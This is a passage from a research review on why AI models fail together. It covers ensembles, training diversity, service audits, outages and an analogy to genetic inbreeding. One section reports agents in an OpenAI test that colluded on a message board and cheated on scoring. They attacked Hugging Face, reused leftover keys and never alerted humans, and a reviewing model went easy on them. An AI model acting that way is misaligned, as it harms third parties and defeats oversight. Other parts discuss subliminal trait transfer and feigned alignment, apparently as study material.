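| Language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

The mixed groups all had the same result because a group chosen at random usually mixes models, languages and prompts. The groups from a single model did worst, so the choice of model mattered most. But even mixed groups achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and increasing the group from three programs to five did not raise that share. On average, reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

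Differences in difficulty probably explain part of the shortfall, because the calculation treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard. But they are a poor explanation for the gap between single-model and mixed groups, since both faced the same problems. That gap is better evidence than the surveys provide that using different models reduces joint failure.

No pair of models was as reliable as GPT-OSS alone, so these results don't show that a buyer should mix models. GPT-OSS reached 0.98, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. With one pair of weak models, a vote among five programs was less reliable than the average program in the vote. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible improvement with three programs and 69% with five. That suggests choosing models by their measured failures works better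 than mixing them at random, but overlap and improvement were measured on the same tests, so the link between them is partly arithmetic. Choosing the pairs on one set of problems and scoring them on another would be a better test.

In this study, the stronger models had more distinctive failures, which seems to contradict the surveys, where more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weak ones have in common. On one problem, for example, 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time came from four models, and none came from the strongest. The twelve models did not include the largest ones then available, so the pattern may not hold among the best current models.

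Different failures can also have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs from 15 problems. In one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. A vote benefits when such programs fail on different inputs, but they might fail together on another set of tests.

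Replacing one language model with another may not be the most useful change. Ghanem lists six things that a model and its checker can share: training data, lineage, training procedure, surrounding software, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Switching vendors gives the two different training procedures and partly different lineages, but usually leaves much of their training data in common. A checker that is not a learned model differs more. The hospital could use an ordinary program that compares every dose with a table of maximum doses. The program would not tend to make the same mistakes as a language model, but it would catch only excessive doses, and it would approve a dangerous one if the table were out of date.

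### Training models in different ways

Developers can change how models are made, while buyers can only choose among finished ones. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared pairs of models that recognise objects in photographs. Some pairs differed only in the random starting point of training, while others differed in their settings, network design, training method or data. The more the training differed, the less the two models' errors were correlated. Combining two models that were each right about 76.5% of the time raised accuracy to 83.4%, removing almost a third of the errors.

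The 2021 result is encouraging, but the most different pairs combined very different kinds of training. One model might learn from photographs labeled by object, and the other from a huge collection of web images and their captions. Commercial language models are more alike, because most learn to predict text from much the same web pages. A small change may achieve little. Goel and colleagues found that a different network design did not seem to be enough to make language models' mistakes differ. The 2021 result therefore shows that varied training can make models' mistakes differ, but it doesn't show how much switching providers would help a buyer.

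Training can also pass a fault from one model to another through data that shows no visible sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

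The trait generally did not pass between models with different base models, but it did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which seem to have had the same starting point. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network. If teacher and student start from the same numbers, a small adjustment that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also tends to move the student's whole network towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. If the student starts from different numbers, the same adjustment has no such connection to the teacher's traits.

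Lineage distance therefore matters here, even though PhyloLM's distances hardly predicted shared wrong answers in Tieman and Markou's tests. Suppose the hospital's two models share a base model, and their developers train both on text from a third model with the same base. A hidden fault in the third model could spread to both, and inspecting the text would not reveal it. Choosing a checker with a different base would prevent this, but a model with any base can still learn a wrong dose from text that states it. The experiments measured whether traits spread, not how often the resulting models fail on the same inputs.

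### Different errors from the same data

Cohen and colleagues showed that a developer with only one dataset can train on it repeatedly to help produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. This helps mainly when errors come from the random choices in a training run, such as its starting point. They also studied how a developer can make sure that errors come from those choices.

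Their answer is to use a stable training method. Take one case, and train twice with the same random choices but with different datasets from the same source. Let *s* be the largest chance, for any case, that the two models disagree. If *s* is small, the random choices largely determine the answer, so repeating the training with new random choices is almost like starting afresh. Let *q* be the chance that one run gets the case wrong, and suppose that it is below a half. Then for a share of datasets of at least 1 − √*s*, the chance that all *k* models get the case wrong is at most

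(2*q* + √*s*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If *q* is 5% and *s* is 1%, the bound for three models is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Three models with separate datasets would all be wrong 0.0125% of the time. The bound is a worst case, so the real rate may be much lower.

The amount of data needed for stability grows roughly with 1/*s*², so an *s* of 1% could take thousands of times as many examples as ordinary training. Training three models on separate datasets takes only three times as many, so Cohen and colleagues recommend separate datasets unless the developer needs stability for some other reason.

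A developer that can't get more data could split what it has among several models. Each would learn from fewer examples and would probably be less accurate, but the models would no longer share the gaps of a single sample. Cohen and colleagues use an earlier theorem about two models that each learn from half of the data. In the simplest setting, where some available rule fits every case perfectly, the guaranteed upper limit on how often both are wrong is lower than the worst-case error rate of one model trained on all the data. Splitting is therefore more attractive when only a joint failure does harm than when each model's own mistakes matter, as they would if two hospitals used one model each.

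A shared base model adds another source of joint failure. Suppose that one base model in ten is bad at a certain kind of prescription, and that products built on a bad base get these prescriptions wrong 82% of the time, while products built on other bases get them wrong 2% of the time. Two products with separately trained bases are then both wrong 1% of the time, but two products that share a base are both wrong 6.8% of the time. The figures match the example of hard and easy inputs in the section on probability theory, with bad base models in place of hard inputs. Adding more products with the same base would not remove this risk.

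Cohen and colleagues ran no experiments, and nobody has shown that their method is practical for training large language models.

### Models that learn from one another's output

As AI-generated text spreads across the web, new models increasingly learn from the output of older ones. A model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to get worse, which researchers call model collapse, because each round loses some rare material and adds some errors. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of models resists collapse better than a single model.

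Hodel and West divided a set of Wikipedia articles equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. The models then wrote continuations of passages from the articles. The researchers pooled and shuffled this new text, divided it equally among the models again, and trained them on it. They did this for ten rounds, and after each round measured how well the models predicted real articles they had not trained on.

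To measure diversity, Hodel and West used an index from ecology called Hill–Shannon diversity. If *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the models' shares of the group, it is

exp(−Σ*w* log *w*)

Four models with equal shares score 4. If one had 85% and the others 5% each, the score would be 1.8. The shares were always equal in this experiment, so the index was the number of models. Unlike the Vendi score that Tieman and Markou used, the index does not account for how similar the models are, so four identical models would also score 4.

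More diversity did not always help. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, because it was trained on all of the original articles, but it then deteriorated quickly. Four models had the best average over all ten rounds. Sixteen models began badly, since each was trained on only a sixteenth of the articles, but they improved with time. When Hodel and West used models almost three times as large, the single model collapsed faster and 16 models had the best ten-round average. Mixing in 10% of real text in each round made the differences smaller but hardly changed the best number of models.

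With 16 models, each one also trained on a sixteenth as much machine-written text per round, and Hodel and West think this alone protects a model once the text has become poor. Two of their additional tests better separate the effect of less text from the effect of diversity. Adding more nearly identical models did not prevent collapse. But pairing models from two families, OPT and GPT-2, gave better results than pairing two models from one family, even though every model received the same amount of text, so real differences between models seem to help.

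Hodel and West measured the models' average ability to predict text, but they did not measure joint failure. Every model in a group could predict well on average and still fail on the same rare passages. Training on a common pool of text might even make the models' failures more alike. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most about 355 million parameters.

### Giving AI systems different values

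Some researchers want AI systems to differ in their goals as well as their training. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes a proposal by Hector Zenil and his colleagues for an ecosystem of AIs with different values and approaches. Each would be only partly aligned with human interests, and none would dominate. If one began to behave harmfully, the others would counterbalance it.

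The proposal starts from the mathematical result that no general method can predict what every possible program will do. An earlier version of the work, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Abrahão, Witkowski and Zenil, 2025), extends this limit to advanced AI and argues that nobody can guarantee the complete alignment of a sufficiently general computing system. It concludes that misalignment is inevitable and that people should manage it through competition between systems.

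Even if the argument is right, it gives little support to the proposed remedy. A group of AI systems is also a computing system, so the same limit would rule out a guarantee for the group. We also can't infer from the lack of a guarantee how often failures will happen. Engineers can't prove that most large programs are free of faults, but some are still far more reliable than others.

Zenil and his colleagues also ran an experiment in which they prompted models to take on roles that prioritized human welfare, the environment, or nothing in particular. They then asked the models ethically provocative questions and tried to push them towards extreme positions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but also hard to correct if they already held one. Open-source models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views. The researchers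 take this as a sign that open models would form a more resilient ecosystem.

The experiment shows that role prompts can produce varied opinions and that some models are easier to persuade than others, but not that the models would fail in different cases. Two copies of one model can argue for opposite policies and still make the same factual error. In Nogueira and colleagues' study of code, changing the prompt barely affected which tests the programs failed. Code and ethical debate are very different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to measure failures directly instead of inferring them from opinions.

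Being easy to influence is also a risk, because if a well-behaved system can talk a harmful one out of its position, a harmful system may be able to talk a well-behaved one into harm. Which happens more often probably depends on how many systems are harmful at the start and how persuasive they are. Variety in goals is also risky where one system can do serious damage alone, because it raises the chance that at least one will try. A stronger test would give a group of AI systems a shared task, make some of them harmful, and count how often the others prevented the damage.

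## Observations of deployed systems and incidents

Experiments can show what makes models fail together, but not how often this happens in products that people use. Evidence of that comes from audits of commercial services, forecasts that researchers can check against events, and incident reports. The incidents include failures of behaviour, in which a model runs normally but gives a wrong answer or does something harmful, and failures of service, in which it gives no answer. A second provider might protect a hospital against only one of these.

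### Inputs that every service gets wrong

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analysed an audit of services sold by companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu. The audit used eleven datasets and covered three tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, recognising the emotion in a face, and recognising a spoken command. For each task, the auditors sent the same test inputs to three rival services every year from 2020 to 2022.

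The all-wrong rate (β) ranged from 0.2% to 18.1%. The last column of the table is the product of the three services' error rates.

| Dataset | Best service wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW (faces) | 27.2% | 18.1% | 3.6% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.001% |

The extra services did help. On a typical dataset, at least one of the other two was right on about half of the inputs that the best service got wrong. But a customer would still have needed to work out which service to believe. The text datasets allowed only two answers, so whenever all three services were wrong about a text, they gave the same wrong answer.

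Toups and colleagues also examined cases in which one service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, 27% of the errors the service could have corrected were on inputs that both rivals also got wrong, but only 10% of its actual corrections were. The improvements therefore mostly helped people who already had a working alternative. In one case, Amazon's service corrected its errors on 78 texts that all three services had failed on, but it began to fail on 78 others that its rivals were already getting wrong. Nearly two-thirds of its corrections were on texts that both rivals already got right.

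The difficulty of the inputs partly explains these shared failures. Ten people had labelled each image in one of the face datasets, and the more they disagreed, the more often all three services failed. But the services also failed together on some images that nearly everyone labelled the same way. Wrong labels could add to the pattern, as faulty answer keys did in Chen's mathematics results, because improving a service cannot correct a wrong label. Toups and colleagues expect shared training data and methods to contribute too, but could not test this because the companies disclose so little about their systems.

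They then compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, using biopsies to establish which were malignant. Both pairs failed together more often than if their failures were independent, and the dermatologists did so more than the models. The models' failures were close to independent on photographs that both dermatologists judged correctly, but the models tended to fail together on those that both dermatologists got wrong. This is a small study of a different task, but it suggests that a hospital's pharmacist may be least reliable on the prescriptions that both of its models get wrong.

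The rate of joint failure also varied with patients' skin tone. For the darkest skin tones, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent, and for the lightest, 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind. A low average rate of joint failure can therefore hide a group of patients for whom the second model adds little protection.

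These services are older than today's language models, and the inputs came from standard test sets instead of customers' own records. The results show how real products behaved on the same inputs, but not how many people those products harmed.

### Three models forecast the same events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise added.

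The way he measures error makes this conclusion too strong. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome, so errors can be highly correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose that half of the events happen and two people each pick a random number between 0 and 1 as their forecast. The variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and the variance of each person's forecasts is 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

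(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

By the formula for the effective number of models, three such people would count as 1.2 forecasters, although they choose their numbers independently. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 also count as 1.2. The models do much better than random guessing. They may well share many mistakes, as the benchmark surveys suggest, but this figure is weak evidence that they do. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove the problem.

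Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had carried over into human forecasts. For 179 questions open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecast shortly before the launch with its forecast from February 2023 or later. The community had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts (correlation 0.20). But both people and models tend to move towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining influence was small and not statistically significant.

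This does not show that people were unaffected. If the true influence was as large as the estimate, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting it. GPT-4o and the other two models did not exist in February 2023, so forecasters could only have consulted earlier ones. The Metaculus community was also much more accurate than any of the three models, so its members had little reason to copy them. Less expert users might rely on a model's forecast more readily.

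### Hundreds of similar agents join an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, and many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Most were trying to find out how the tests were scored so that they could cheat.

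METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI research model and about 5% were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it ran both models with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and another that kept going but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. METR searched the records of about 1,300 agents and found between three and six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

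The 700 agents did not decide independently. They were near-copies and read one another's messages, and one justified continuing partly because its "peers" were "doing it". In this respect the attack resembled a crop epidemic. A fault can also pass between models through the systems they share. On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the software store.

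The incident is not evidence of whether different providers' models would have diverged, because it involved many copies of similar agents acting alike and no agents from other providers. GPT-5.6 Sol provides little further evidence because it came from the same developer, and its small share of the attackers depends on both how many of its copies found the board and how willing they were to attack. According to The Decoder, METR has recorded dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Agents from different providers can evidently all misbehave, but separate incidents cannot show whether they would do so in the same situation. To find out, researchers would have to give several companies' agents the same impossible task and the same opportunity to cheat, with and without a message board.

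Even similar agents sometimes restrained one another. One agent found it could send email from a computer the group had broken into, and asked the board whether to write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first dropped the idea.

METR's investigation also illustrates the risk of using a model to check models like itself. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. They found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated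 the concern. A model from another company might have judged the case more severely, or it might have made the same mistake.

### Three services fail on the same morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

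| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | First fix at 15:17, then more errors | A routing error |

Ticong calculates that all three were affected at once for 93 minutes. That is the time from the start of ChatGPT's problems to the end of Claude's, so it may include a period between ChatGPT's two faults when ChatGPT was working. Users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed an outage.

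An overlap this long would be surprising if outages were independent. If three services were each down for 100 hours a year at random times, all three would be down together for an average of 8,760 × (100/8,760)³ hours a year, or about 47 seconds. Real outages may cluster during working hours, when more people use the services and engineers make more changes, so some overlap is likely even without a shared fault.

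The Claude and Grok outages may have had a common cause. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes a data centre in Memphis whose chips belong to SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed an agreement to use all of the data centre's computing capacity. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that it was unclear which partners the company meant. Anthropic also rents computers from other companies, and its explanation of Claude's outage did not mention Memphis. Both systems depend on SpaceXAI, but nobody has confirmed that this dependency caused Claude's outage.

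Another suggestion, which ITPro attributes to users of the social network X, is that people who could not reach Claude or Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that traffic from Claude had this effect, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. But the mechanism is plausible, because if three services have equal traffic and two fail, the third would have to handle three times its usual load to serve everyone. A backup that works for one hospital might then fail when every hospital turns to it at once. A failure at a large cloud company seems a less likely cause, since CircleID reports that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare had announced no major incidents at the time.

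Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports a similar episode in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity went down on the same morning. The article raises the possibility of a wider infrastructure problem but doesn't identify one.

Differences in how models reason don't protect against outages. Models that never make the same mistake will still go down together if they share a data centre that fails. Running copies of a single model in separate data centres may prevent this. The number of providers is therefore a better guide to protection against outages than to protection against wrong answers, provided that the buyer also checks which computers and networks each provider depends on. Ticong recommends testing the backup by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. A hospital that tried this might discover, before an outage, that its backup model lacks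 access to patient records.

### Why the record is so thin

Financial authorities have warned about many firms relying on the same few models. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that a weakness common to widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, drew attention to firms' dependence on a small number of AI suppliers. Both warnings concern what could happen and are not records of losses caused by a shared model error.

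None of the cases above documents language models from different providers making the same harmful mistake in everyday use. The commercial audit measured joint failures on test data, and the forecasting study measured them on old questions. The Hugging Face attack involved one developer. The outages involved several providers, but nobody has established a common cause.

Such failures may be rare, but they would also be easy to miss. Toups and colleagues point out that a company usually cannot see the decisions other companies make about the same person. If five employers' models wrongly reject an applicant, each employer sees one ordinary rejection. Two models that agree on a wrong dose for a patient look like a successful check, whereas everyone notices an outage within minutes. If the patient later falls ill, the hospital may blame the illness or the doctor, and it may no longer have the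 models' answers.

Even conspicuous incidents can take time to identify. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect its tests with the attack until 20 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Public databases can also be unreliable. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) dates the September 2026 outage to June 2024 and tentatively links it to Microsoft Azure. Someone counting incidents from that database could record the outage in the wrong year and attribute it to the wrong company.

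A useful record would contain the input, each model's answer and the correct answer once someone had established it. The hospital could keep one for its own prescriptions, including a random sample of those its models agreed on. If it recorded only the disagreements, it would miss every case in which the models gave the same wrong answer.

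## Where the comparison between genes and models holds and fails

No published work seems to compare neutral genetic diversity directly with diversity among AI models. Tieman and Markou come closest, but they use response diversity, a concept from ecology, to explain why a buyer learns little about joint failure from counting providers. PhyloLM uses a distance measure from population genetics, but Yax and colleagues did not ask whether the variation it measures is neutral. VentureBeat's *generative inbreeding and its risk to human culture* compares human writing to a gene pool and training on AI-made text to inbreeding. That analogy concerns training data and does not address how a set of finished models behaves. Each parallel or difference below is therefore an inference from two separate literatures unless it is attributed to a named source.

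### What carries over

Models share the problem that Teixeira and Huber centrally identify in genetics, which is that a general measure of difference need not track the difference that matters. Neural networks contain a purer kind of neutral variation than genomes do.

A network passes its input through hidden units, each of which does a small calculation, and then combines their results. Suppose that a tiny network with two hidden units turns a number *x* into

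2 × max(0, *x* − 1) − 1 × max(0, *x* − 3)

Here max(0, *x* − 1) means *x* − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. The first unit has a threshold of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the second has a threshold of 3 and an outgoing weight of −1. If *x* is 5, the units produce 4 and 2, and the output is 8 − 2 = 6. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, moves every number in the network's description but leaves the output the same for every *x*, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

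| Network | Thresholds | Outgoing weights | Distance from the original | Output when *x* is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 3 | 2, −1 | 0 | 6 |
| Units swapped | 3, 1 | −1, 2 | 5.1 | 6 |
| One threshold changed | 1, 4 | 2, −1 | 1 | 7 |

The distance is the straight-line distance between the lists of four numbers. By this measure, the swapped network is farther from the original than the network in the last row is, although it always gives the same answer as the original. The network in the last row has almost the same numbers as the original but gives a different answer whenever *x* is above 3.

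Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey many such changes. A layer of *n* units has *n*! possible orders, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) puts the number for a whole network at no less than the product of its layers' numbers. Two layers of ten units each can therefore have about 13 trillion arrangements that behave identically. In networks like the one above, a developer can also double everything that goes into a unit and halve its outgoing weight without changing any answer. A rescaled network may learn at a different speed if the developer trains it further, so rescaling resembles Mergeay's conditionally neutral variants, which have no effect until conditions change.

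Nobody chooses AI models by the distance between their weights, and most buyers can't see the weights. The example proves only that a large measured difference can be worthless. Tests are needed to find out whether the measures people do use have the same fault. In one such test, PhyloLM's distances hardly predicted shared wrong answers.

The arithmetic of inbreeding carries over as well. An animal gets a recessive disease only if both of its copies of a gene are faulty, just as a wrong dose gets past two models only if both are wrong. Let *q* be the share of faulty gene copies in a population. Let *F* be the inbreeding coefficient, the chance that an animal's two copies both descend from a single copy in a recent ancestor. By a standard formula, the share of animals with two faulty copies is

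*q*² + *F* × *q*(1 − *q*)

If two models each fail at rate *p* and their error correlation is ρ, they are both wrong at the rate

*p*² + ρ × *p*(1 − *p*)

The formulas are the same. If 5% of the copies of a gene are faulty, 0.25% of animals get the disease without inbreeding, and 1.4% get it if every pair of parents is brother and sister (an *F* of 0.25). Likewise, two models that are each wrong on 5% of questions are both wrong on 1.4% of them when ρ is 0.25. Inbreeding and correlation make existing faults coincide more often, without creating more faulty copies or making either model less accurate.

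### Why neutral DNA is informative and a list of providers is not

Geneticists can estimate *F* from DNA that has no effect on health. When a brother and sister mate, about a quarter of their offspring's genome consists of matching stretches from a recent ancestor, and disease genes are as likely as neutral DNA to lie in those stretches. The same link holds in small populations over many generations. As Kardos and colleagues explain, a small population loses heterozygosity as fast as it becomes inbred, so neutral variation falls as the danger grows. Losing neutral variation harms no animal, but it has the same cause as the growing danger.

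Provider count has no such tie to ρ. If a fourth company enters the market, the correlation among the first three companies' models does not change, and the new model may be as correlated with them as they are with one another. A merger between two companies changes neither company's existing model. Surveys have found that models from different companies share slightly fewer wrong answers than models from the same company do, so provider count is somewhat informative. But that pattern lasts only as long as companies keep making different choices about data and training, and no mechanism like inheritance forces them to.

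Lineage distance has a firmer basis, because models descended from the same base inherit its faults along with its knowledge. In the subliminal-learning experiments, hidden traits generally spread only between models with the same base. Even so, a buyer can infer less from the lineage of models than from that of animals, because unrelated models can learn the same wrong dose from one web page, while unrelated animals rarely acquire the same new mutation.

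The correlation ρ can also vary by subject. Two models might make almost the same mistakes about older drugs and quite different ones about allergies. A geneticist can use one part of the genome to estimate average inbreeding in the rest, but nobody has found a neutral part of a model's behaviour that shows how its errors in medicine overlap with another model's.

### Shared text and shared teachers

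Developers often take training text from the same sources. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the scraped data sets described in developers' technical papers frequently overlap. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measured the overlap between open collections of Arabic, Turkish and Hindi text, many of which derive from the web archive Common Crawl. FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, which separate teams filtered from the archive, share 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish text.

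Some collections overlapped much less. CulturaX shared 9.16 billion Arabic tokens with C4 but only 0.41 billion with ArabicWeb24. A collection made from academic PDFs shared almost no text with the other Arabic sources. Developers can therefore find different text if they look for it, although these figures cover open collections and may not describe the training data of the largest commercial models.

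Buyers can't easily check the commercial data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. By then, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing. None of the 39 mentioned the data sources that were the subject of lawsuits over AI training, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* now covers 80 summaries, lists 46 models without one, and describes vague and incomplete information. The hospital could not use these summaries to work out how much training text its two suppliers share.

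Matching errors are indirect evidence that models learned from the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models from competing developers on the features of writing systems, such as whether a script represents sounds. For each feature, the study compared each model's error rate with the rate expected from guessing based on how common the feature is. These differences correlated between models at 0.903 to 0.976, with a mean of 0.937. The developers used different network designs, mixtures of text and alignment procedures, so the paper suggests that the similarity comes from the written record all the models learned from. That explanation is reasonable, but some features may be harder to recognise than others, in which case models with no text in common would also make similar errors.

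There is much less evidence about distillation between companies. Tieman and Markou suggest that training data, architectures, pipelines and "potentially distillation" have made the 38 models in their study alike, but present this as an intuition. A common teacher could also explain why the Google and Writer models in Kim and colleagues' survey gave almost exactly the same wrong answers, but so could a common base model. Distillation can certainly pass on faults, but outsiders can't tell how many of today's shared errors come from it.

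### Shared methods

Companies also use similar methods in post-training. Spiro suggests that training on human ratings may give models similar habits in judging how likely things are, though he did not test this. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) ask whether techniques for making AI systems behave safely would fail under the same conditions.

The argument starts from defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. Extra protections, like extra models, help little if they all fail together.

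Dung and Mai chose seven techniques:

- *Human ratings*: people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains it to earn high ratings.
- *AI ratings*: another model does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training*: a more capable model learns from the imperfect judgements of a less capable supervisor.
- *Debate*: two models argue opposing sides, and a person picks the winner.
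- *Representation engineering*: researchers find patterns of activity inside a network that go with concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person divides a hard task among weaker models, and the developer trains a stronger model on the combined result.
- *Scientist AI*: a proposed system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

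They then considered seven conditions that might defeat each technique.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
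| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on one narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave widely | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Dung and Mai left three cases undecided: the cost of debate, and whether extreme capabilities or collusion would defeat Scientist AI.

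Human ratings, AI ratings and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this to all three relying on the standard sequence of pretraining, sample answers and feedback. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so they might work well together if developers can make them compatible.

Suppose one of the hospital's suppliers trains its model with human ratings and the other with AI ratings. If neither kind of rater can tell a correct dose from a confident wrong one, both suppliers will train their models to sound right. The techniques that overlap most are also the cheapest, so companies that each choose an affordable method may end up with a common weakness, as the seed companies did with Texas cytoplasm.

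Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Two techniques may fail under the same condition without the resulting models failing on the same inputs. For example, both suppliers' models could learn bad habits from poor ratings and still get different prescriptions wrong. Some entries in Dung and Mai's table are also debatable. They list iterated amplification there as safe from deception and collusion, but describe it in the accompanying discussion as possibly prone to both.

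### Do better models become alike?

Some researchers expect models to become more similar even if their developers share nothing. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks improve, their representations, the lists of numbers into which they convert inputs, converge on the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, text and photographs are the shadows, and networks recover the reality that produced them.

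Huh and colleagues give three main reasons why networks might come to represent the world in similar ways. Each additional task a network must perform rules out some ways of representing the world. Larger networks are also more likely to reach the best solution, while smaller ones fall short of it in different ways. Finally, networks tend to settle on simple solutions that fit the data, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks, which narrows the range of solutions they reach.

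"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using photographs and their captions. For each photograph, it found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. It then found the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly to that photograph's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten photographs. If three did, the score was 0.3. Better language models matched vision models more closely. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to each other.

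Later work disputes how much of this convergence is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can score as more similar by chance. They represent each input with more numbers, and they have more layers, so a search for the best-matching pair of layers has more chances to find a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the photographs, and recalculated the similarity many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

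(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

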